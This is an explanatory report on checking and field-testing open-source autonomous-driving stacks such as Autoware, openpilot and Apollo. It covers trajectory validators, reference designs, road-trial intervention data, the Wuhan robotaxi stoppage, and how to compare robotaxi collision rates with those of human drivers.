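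According to the Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory Checker*, the shape check tests for impossible numbers, points too far apart, turns too sharp for the vehicle, sudden changes of direction and excessive sideways acceleration. These tests help protect against a malfunctioning planner, but a smooth, well-formed trajectory can still run through a pedestrian halfway along a street. None of the four groups of checks clearly covers that case, so the planner and the separate emergency braking have to handle it.

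The age check may also miss the stalled sensor from the hedge example, because it measures the age of the trajectory, not the age of the LiDAR scan used to plan it. The integrator should test this by interrupting the LiDAR data.

By default, the validator publishes an invalid trajectory unchanged. Under the documented settings, it also sends an error to the diagnostics system after a single invalid trajectory. The vehicle's response then depends on how the integrator has set up the rest of the system. The validator probably publishes invalid trajectories by default because cutting off the trajectory can itself be dangerous, but a shuttle operator should decide deliberately whether to keep this setting.

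The validator's documentation contradicts itself about what options 1 and 2 do. In the text, option 1 stops publishing and option 2 repeats the last valid trajectory. In the parameter table, option 1 repeats the last valid trajectory and option 2 does so with a "soft stop". The documented soft stop limits deceleration and how quickly braking builds up, so a shuttle at 15 km/h would need about 15 metres to stop, twice the distance at which a pedestrian behind the hedge becomes visible. An integrator can find out what each option does by feeding the validator a bad trajectory in simulation and watching its output.

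openpilot puts its last check in a separate place. Its commands reach the car through a small microcontroller that comma.ai calls the panda, which runs its own short program and blocks any steering or speed command outside fixed limits. comma.ai's safety rules require that the driver can always take back control at once, by braking or pressing cancel, and that the car never changes its path too quickly for the driver to react. The company says that it tests this program automatically and keeps a closet of ten devices that continuously replay recorded drives.

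A crash in openpilot's neural network therefore can't disable the limits, and the program that enforces them is short enough for an engineer to read in a reasonable time. However, the panda has no information about where pedestrians are. It keeps the car's movements mild enough for an attentive human to correct, which doesn't help in a shuttle that has no such person aboard. A separate processor is still a good idea for Autoware's integrators to borrow. They have to supply the vehicle interface anyway and could put similar limits there, provided that the limits still allow a full emergency stop.

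### The Autoware Index

An integrator may also want packages from outside the main project, such as a driver for an unusual sensor. The Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Index* lists community packages and records whether each one builds and passes its tests against the latest Autoware release. A command compares the integrator's selection with these results and reports an error if a package has failed, changed or disappeared. The integrator can run this command automatically before every build.

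The foundation repeats the tests every night only for packages registered by branch, a line of development that keeps changing. It does not run nightly tests on packages registered at a fixed version. For the shuttle, a fixed version is usually the better choice because it keeps the sensor driver from changing overnight, but the integrator then has to repeat the tests whenever Autoware changes.

A pass also means only that the package works with Autoware according to its own tests. A LiDAR driver can pass even if the sensor position in its settings is ten centimetres away from where the sensor is actually mounted.

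### Reference Designs

The Autoware Foundation is using its Reference Designs to try to narrow the gap between general software and a particular vehicle. According to the Foundation's *Reference design*, each one combines a list of software modules, model versions and parameters with a deployment profile that covers the vehicle, its operating conditions and its use. Others should then be able to reproduce the system.

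日本時事新聞 reported that each design will state its current stage of development and separate the abilities it aims for from the results it has demonstrated. This is the right information to record, because it gives an assessor something definite to examine. One of the planned lines is a campus shuttle. Developers are also meant to be able to compare rule-based and learned planners under the same conditions.

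Much of the published material is less specific. The foundation has guidelines for private cars, low-speed vehicles and off-road vehicles, all aimed at technology readiness level 6, which normally means a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment. The guideline for private cars doesn't prescribe a vehicle, and the low-speed guideline, which covers shuttles, leaves the chassis, sensors and computer flexible. Many sections of the off-road guideline haven't been written yet. An integrator can use these documents to plan a design, but they can't include a braking table or stopping distance because the vehicle hasn't been chosen.

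Some more definite designs exist. The foundation's index marks Vision Pilot, a Level 2 system with a human driver, as a Reference Design. In September, TIER IV (2026) announced a reference design for autonomous racing karts, intended for participants in a driving competition. Neither closely resembles a shuttle that carries passengers among pedestrians.

The Autoware Foundation's *Find Your Reference Design* lists a bus and a robotaxi as example production platforms. It gives the key feature of both as a "comfortable and safe ride", which is an aspiration or a marketing claim unless test results support it. The conceptual designs on the same page come with performance targets, but a hypothetical target of detecting pedestrians at 30 metres, for example, would not show that any vehicle had met it.

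Even with a finished shuttle design, the integrator would still have work to do, because two shuttles of the same model can have differently worn brakes and slightly different sensor angles, and the route itself changes, for example when a hedge by a crossing grows. But starting from a tested combination would remove many of the choices that now go wrong without anyone noticing, provided the integrator records every departure from it.

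### What integrators publish

TIER IV's *About a DevOps Solution, L4 V&V* describes a service the company sells to help with this work. The service supplies driving data, simulation and evaluation tools, a verification and validation process, and support for on-site tests. TIER IV also states that it has obtained Level 4 certification from Japan's transport ministry at ALFALINK Sagamihara. These are company statements on a page meant to attract customers, but the certification is a more substantial claim than a general promise of safety because it involved a government body and a particular site. For the same reason, it doesn't transfer to someone who installs Autoware elsewhere.

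University teams have less to sell and sometimes disclose more about their work. Meka, Gutha and colleagues (2026) describe updating their university's test vehicle to Autoware 0.45.1. They removed old custom packages, updated the vehicle interfaces and put the software into Docker images, which make the same combination easier to reinstall. They then checked the maps, localization and obstacle detection in real drives and tuned the planning and control. They also published their code. A shuttle operator could follow much the same order, but a passenger service needs evidence that a research car with engineers on board doesn't.

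The operator also needs a written incident plan. Somebody must have the authority to stop every shuttle running the same software, and somebody must save the recordings and settings before anyone restarts the computer. If the cause is in shared code, the operator should also tell the project, since other vehicles may have the same fault.

### What changes when the planner is learned

A reviewer can read the developer's cyclist fix if it is a changed line in the rule-based planner, but not if it consists of new weights for the Diffusion Planner, the numbers that training produces. In its AI policy, the foundation asks contributors whether a colleague could review their code line by line and safely modify it in two years. Nobody could do that with the weights, so checking such a fix depends almost entirely on tests.

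The version numbers can also mislead. In a June 2026 description of the planner, Autoware explains that a new major version changes the model's structure or its inputs and outputs, while a minor version changes only the weights. The software can use a new minor version directly. This rule works for compatibility, but new weights can change how the shuttle behaves at every crossing on its route, so integrators should validate even a minor version as they would a new planner.

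Autoware makes it possible to track model versions. Its installer downloads a fixed version of each model, and Autoware identifies the one in release 2.0.0 as version 5.0. Training information is less complete. The version history in the June description ends at version 1.0, which added 4.0 million synthetic data points and 1.5 million real ones. These figures don't describe the model an integrator would install today, though more recent details may be available with the models themselves.

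The learned planner also starts each trajectory from random noise and may produce different paths in the same situation, so the shuttle's team would need to run each scenario many times.

The planned safety gate is supposed to catch such failures, but it has gaps. Autoware lists built-in checks for the vehicle's limits, map boundaries, traffic lights and crosswalks. It lists no general collision check, although the later ranking step does consider safety risk. The Autoware Foundation's *Trajectory Selector*, from June 2026, says the gate rejects a trajectory only if it fails a check that the integrator has chosen to enforce. Missing traffic-light data doesn't stop the process.

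The same description lists the predicted objects from Autoware's ordinary perception module among the gate's inputs, but no point cloud, so the gate would probably share the detector's mistakes. The older planning validator receives a point cloud with the ground removed, so it has at least some chance of detecting an obstacle that the detector failed to recognise. An integrator who eventually switches on the gate would benefit from keeping the validator running behind it.

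## What vehicles on real roads show

A shuttle can pass every test before release and still fail on the road because its computer loses its connection to the steering or a delivery van blocks its lane. Road trials reveal such problems, but the information published about them varies. University teams often describe their software and settings in detail but drive only a few hundred or a few thousand kilometres. Baidu's robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of kilometres, but outsiders know very little about their settings.

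### Fitting Autoware to a real car

A team at the University at Buffalo has upgraded Autoware twice on the same car, a 2017 Lincoln MKZ. *An Old Dog with New Tricks* (Korzelius, Vadranapu and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from Autoware.AI to Autoware Universe. Much of the trouble arose at the interfaces between components. The satellite receiver didn't save configuration changes until the team updated the receiver's firmware. The new firmware sent messages in a different format, so the team also had to change its own translation program.

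The team checked the controls in a car park before driving on its test track. It then recorded one drive by a human and one by Autoware. Autoware steered much like the human, kept to the speed limits better and stopped at the stop sign. This shows that the integration worked, but one drive is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

The paper's calibration table appears to contain a mistake. It gives the LiDAR's orientation as a matrix whose three columns should be at right angles to one another, but two of the printed columns are almost 97 degrees apart. The car drove well, so this is probably a misprint, but anyone who copied the numbers into an identical car would be entering an orientation that no sensor can have.

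*Driving On* (Meka, Gutha and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the next upgrade, to version 0.45.1, Autoware sent no commands to move or brake the car until the team's vehicle interface subscribed to the `emergency_command` message. This safeguard is sensible because a vehicle that can't receive an emergency signal shouldn't drive itself, but it also means that an interface that worked with an older version can stop working after an upgrade. The team also had to replace the car's graphics card, which didn't support the software libraries that the new version needed.

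The researchers recalibrated the table that converts acceleration requests into throttle and brake commands. They report that the new brake table imitates human driving 52.1% better than the default, but their figures don't support this well. The average braking torque was 199.2 newton-metres in manual driving, 186.5 with the default table and 96.4 with the calibrated one. They give 152.1 as the calibrated table's error, but their results list that number as the difference between the two tables. The drives may have needed different amounts of braking, so the averages don't prove that the default was better either. A shuttle's integrator would learn more by braking repeatedly from the same speed and measuring the stopping distance.

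Other teams have had similar difficulties. *Overcoming Autoware-Ubuntu Incompatibility in Autonomous Driving Systems-Equipped Vehicles* (Zhang, 2024) describes version conflicts between Autoware.AI, the Ubuntu operating system and ROS on a Chrysler Pacifica. In *A Practical Guide to Building a White-Box End-to-End Autonomous Driving Testbed*, Tsuruoka, Nomoto and colleagues connected Autoware to a drive-by-wire car for security research and used it to study emergency stops and attacks on pedestrian detection. They blame a lack of documentation for the difficulty of such work, as do Korzelius and colleagues.

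The Hongqi cars running the public version of Apollo have produced less evidence about driving. Cheng and colleagues follow one change to Apollo 11.0's LiDAR detector in detail, but they checked it with four frames of synthetic data, which is enough to show that the new code runs but not that it detects pedestrians better.

### Thirty interventions in 236 kilometres

The most informative road test of Autoware comes from the Technical University of Munich. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous...* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes 236 kilometres of driving in a Volkswagen van over four days in September 2025, on city streets, rural roads and a section of motorway. Each ride had a safety driver, a software operator and a remote operator.

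The van ran Autoware Universe 0.41.1 with many changes. The team raised the top speed to 100 km/h, retrained the LiDAR detector and trained a traffic-light classifier to recognise green arrows, so the results describe this modified van rather than the default release.

People took control 30 times in 26 rides, or about once every eight kilometres. Six rides needed no intervention. An expert reviewed the recordings and assigned a main cause to each takeover.

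| Cause | Interventions | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lost objects | 8 | Autoware stopped detecting something that was still there |
| Parked vehicles | 6 | The van stopped behind vehicles in its lane and didn't go round them |
| Over-cautious driver | 6 | The safety driver took over although the van was driving safely |
| Traffic lights | 4 | Autoware misread three red lights and failed to detect a green one |
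| Vehicle interface | 3 | The software lost its connection to the vehicle's controls |
| Hidden traffic | 2 | Another vehicle blocked the view of a hazard |
| Localization | 1 | The estimated position drifted by about two metres on the motorway |

The interface failures were among the most dangerous. The connection dropped twice while the van was steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. The third failure happened at a traffic light, where only a complete restart would have restored the connection. Tests that stop at the planner's output can't reveal this fault, because the planner may have produced a good path.

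In one of the lost-object cases, Autoware stopped detecting a bus ahead and the van began to accelerate toward it. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights without an intervention. This 98.7% success rate can be misleading, because at that rate a shuttle that passed one light 40 times a day would need help about every two days.

One of the hidden hazards was an oncoming car behind a bus during a left turn. Autoware's module for hidden hazards considers only pedestrians. The team found the intersection module inadequate too and switched both off. That may have been reasonable for the van's route, but the campus shuttle passes a hedge that hides pedestrians, so its integrator should test the hidden-hazard module before copying this configuration.

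Seegert and colleagues argue that their intervention rate, which is much higher than rates from simulation, shows a gap between simulation and reality. The comparison is weak because the simulation study they cite estimated crashes, about three per thousand miles, and most interventions don't prevent a crash. Recreating the 30 cases in simulation would be a better test. If Autoware never loses track of the bus in simulation, the team will have found something specific that the simulator leaves out.

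Intervention counts also depend on the safety driver and on what is counted. A more relaxed driver might have avoided the six unnecessary interventions but reacted too late to one of the others. The team left out two further rides because it knew the LiDAR detector wasn't working. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of driving software, but a bus operator would have to count those rides as failures. In studies of California test reports, rates range from 0.0002 to 3 interventions per mile, and critics say companies report inconsistently.

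### The iseAuto shuttle

The iseAuto shuttle, from Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) in Estonia, is closer to the campus example. TalTech's *ISEAUTO v1* describes the original vehicle, which used ROS and Autoware.AI. *Use case of Autonomous Vehicle shuttle and passenger acceptance analysis* (Kalda, Sell and Soe, 2021) reports that three later shuttles based on that prototype carried 514 passengers in June and July 2020 on a 2.4-kilometre route through a business park. The shuttles drove in open traffic at about 20 km/h, below the 30 km/h limit, with a safety operator on board. The paper doesn't name their driving software, so it is unclear whether they ran Autoware.

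Before granting permission, the authorities inspected the vehicles and watched test drives on a closed site. They checked the brakes and how the shuttle detected objects of different sizes, handed control to the safety operator and responded to computer problems. They then held a driving exam on the actual route. The shuttle's integrator could run much the same checks even on a private campus.

The three shuttles covered 2,500 kilometres and had one collision, when a private car ignored a give-way sign and pulled out at the last second. Kalda and colleagues report that neither a technical fault nor the safety operator caused it, and that the police investigated it quickly. Badly parked cars made the shuttles stop suddenly, but every passenger had a seat and a seatbelt. The pilot ran only in summer, so it provides no evidence about driving in snow.

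The university now tests iseAuto in a digital copy of the campus before testing it on a track. *Use Case #1 AV Shuttle*, on roboticlab.eu, explains that the team repeats selected scenarios on the track, compares the recordings and uses the differences to correct the simulation. This is a good method, but the description gives no example of a failure that simulation missed.

Simulation can also produce failures that a properly tuned vehicle wouldn't have. In *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, a thesis from the same university, Roberts (2025) points out that a simulated attack may succeed because nobody adapted the software to the vehicle and route. Running the same scenario on a tuned vehicle can help distinguish bad tuning from a real vulnerability.

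The second-generation shuttle, begun in 2022, uses Autoware Universe. TalTech also gave it new safety controllers and redundant communication, which could help with interface failures like those in the Munich van.

### Autoware in public transport

Autoware has also driven a bus on a public route in Fukaya, Japan. Seegert and colleagues note that the researchers there were testing a tool that records manual interventions and did not analyse what caused them. To learn from a permit such as TIER IV's Level 4 certification at ALFALINK Sagamihara, an integrator would need to know its conditions, including the route, top speed, weather limits and whether someone must supervise on board or remotely. It would also need the record of stops and interventions after the service began.

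A company can be involved with Autoware without using it to drive its vehicles. Autoware's *CES Community Demo #2* (2025) describes BrightDrive, which has deployed Level 4 buses in Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Austria. BrightDrive has its own driving software and is evaluating selected Autoware components, so its buses are not evidence of Autoware's safety.

### Apollo Go and the Wuhan stoppage

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, is far larger than any of these projects. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Baidu reported that the service operated in 28 cities and had driven more than 350 million kilometres in automated mode, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). More than 240 million of those kilometres were fully driverless. Apollo Go began road tests in London in July with Uber and Freenow.

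The service's best-documented failure began on the evening of 31 March 2026, when many of its cars stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu reports at least 100 cars, while the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports 80 to 100. The traffic police preliminarily found a system failure and reported that the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. 凤凰网 reports several rear-end collisions, as does the Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*.

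The emergency controls worked better for some passengers than for others. One passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an agent, who blamed a network fault. The door opened normally and the passenger left. Another passenger said the system kept cutting off emergency calls and that reaching customer service took more than 20 phone calls, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). 凤凰网 also reports that one person was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

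The most detailed explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud service and responded by stopping where they were. 凤凰网 presents this as the cause but gives no source. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of an official investigation. In September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, and had not answered another news outlet's questions.

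Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents...* that China began authorising robotaxis again in July after a pause of several months. The cars returned to parts of Wuhan in early August, mostly on the outskirts. The restart suggests that officials accepted some remedy, but no finding has been published, so outsiders cannot judge whether it addressed the cause.

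An industry source quoted in the Chinese press defended the stoppage, saying it was probably a safety response. Stopping may well be the best choice when one car has a problem on a quiet street, but it is much worse when a hundred cars stop at once on busy roads, where passengers can't safely get out and other drivers may hit the stopped cars from behind. China's draft safety standard would require a vehicle to handle lost communication with its own onboard systems. An integrator whose shuttle relies on a remote operator should cut the connection during a test drive and check where the shuttle stops.

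### What caused the reported events

The table covers the main events on public roads described above and an alleged pedestrian collision that the AI Incident Database lists based on one report.

| Event | Is the cause known? | Was public framework code involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Munich van loses its vehicle interface | Partly: the connection failed, but the paper doesn't explain why | Autoware was driving, but the team traced the fault to the hardware interface |
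| Munich van loses objects and misreads lights | Partly: the researchers traced it to perception | Yes, with retrained models |
| iseAuto collision | Yes: another driver failed to give way | Unclear |
| Wuhan stoppage | No cause disclosed by Apollo Go as of September 2026 | None identified |
| Alleged collision between a Baidu robotaxi and a pedestrian | Unclear | None identified |

No published official finding blames any of these events on a wrong setting or a badly calibrated sensor, but this is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. Police can easily establish that a driver ignored a sign, but they would need the vehicle's settings and recordings to discover that its LiDAR was misaligned by two degrees. If the operator doesn't keep or share those records, the report may give the cause only as "system failure".

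The Munich interface failures most closely resemble the integration faults described in earlier sections, although the finding comes from the research team, not an official investigator. An integrator can test for the same problem by disconnecting the interface during a slow turn on a closed site, with someone ready to brake.

### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, claims that Apollo Go's safety record is about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately...* (2026). This could be true, but what it means depends on whether Baidu counted insurance claims, injuries or something else.

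Checking how Baidu's robotaxis compare with human drivers would require data on how far the cars drove and under what conditions. Baidu would have to break down the distance by road type, speed, weather and time of day, and separate driverless trips from those with a safety driver. It would also have to report every collision above a fixed threshold, including those it considered the other driver's fault. The human figures should come from the same roads and use the same threshold. Otherwise, the comparison could be between robotaxis on selected city streets and people driving everywhere, or between complete electronic records and police files that omit many minor collisions.

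Distance matters because serious crashes are rare. If no events occur over a given distance, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three events over that distance. Driving 236 kilometres without a collision would therefore be compatible with a rate of one collision every 79 kilometres. The iseAuto pilot's single collision in 2,500 kilometres is compatible with anything from one every 450 kilometres to one every 99,000 kilometres.

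Apollo Go's 240 million driverless kilometres are enough to measure the rate of ordinary collisions quite precisely, if outsiders can see every collision. Even no deaths over that distance would only rule out death rates above about one per 80 million kilometres. These calculations assume that crashes happen independently and that the risk stays the same, but a software update can change the risk overnight, and the Wuhan stoppage shows that many cars can fail together.

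A collision rate would also miss much of what went wrong in Wuhan, such as passengers being stranded on elevated roads. A fair record would include stoppages, failed emergency calls and remote interventions. Baidu holds most of this information. News reports and incident databases provide some independent evidence, but they tend to record dramatic events and don't show how far the vehicles drove without incident.

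Even a complete and excellent record for Apollo Go would not validate another organisation's installation of the public Apollo, because Apollo Go uses different software and has its own vehicles, maps, maintenance staff and remote operators. If its record improves because remote staff resolve difficult situations quickly, a street sweeper that runs the public Apollo without such staff gets no benefit. The sweeper's operator has to collect its own evidence, starting with the distance driven and every intervention.
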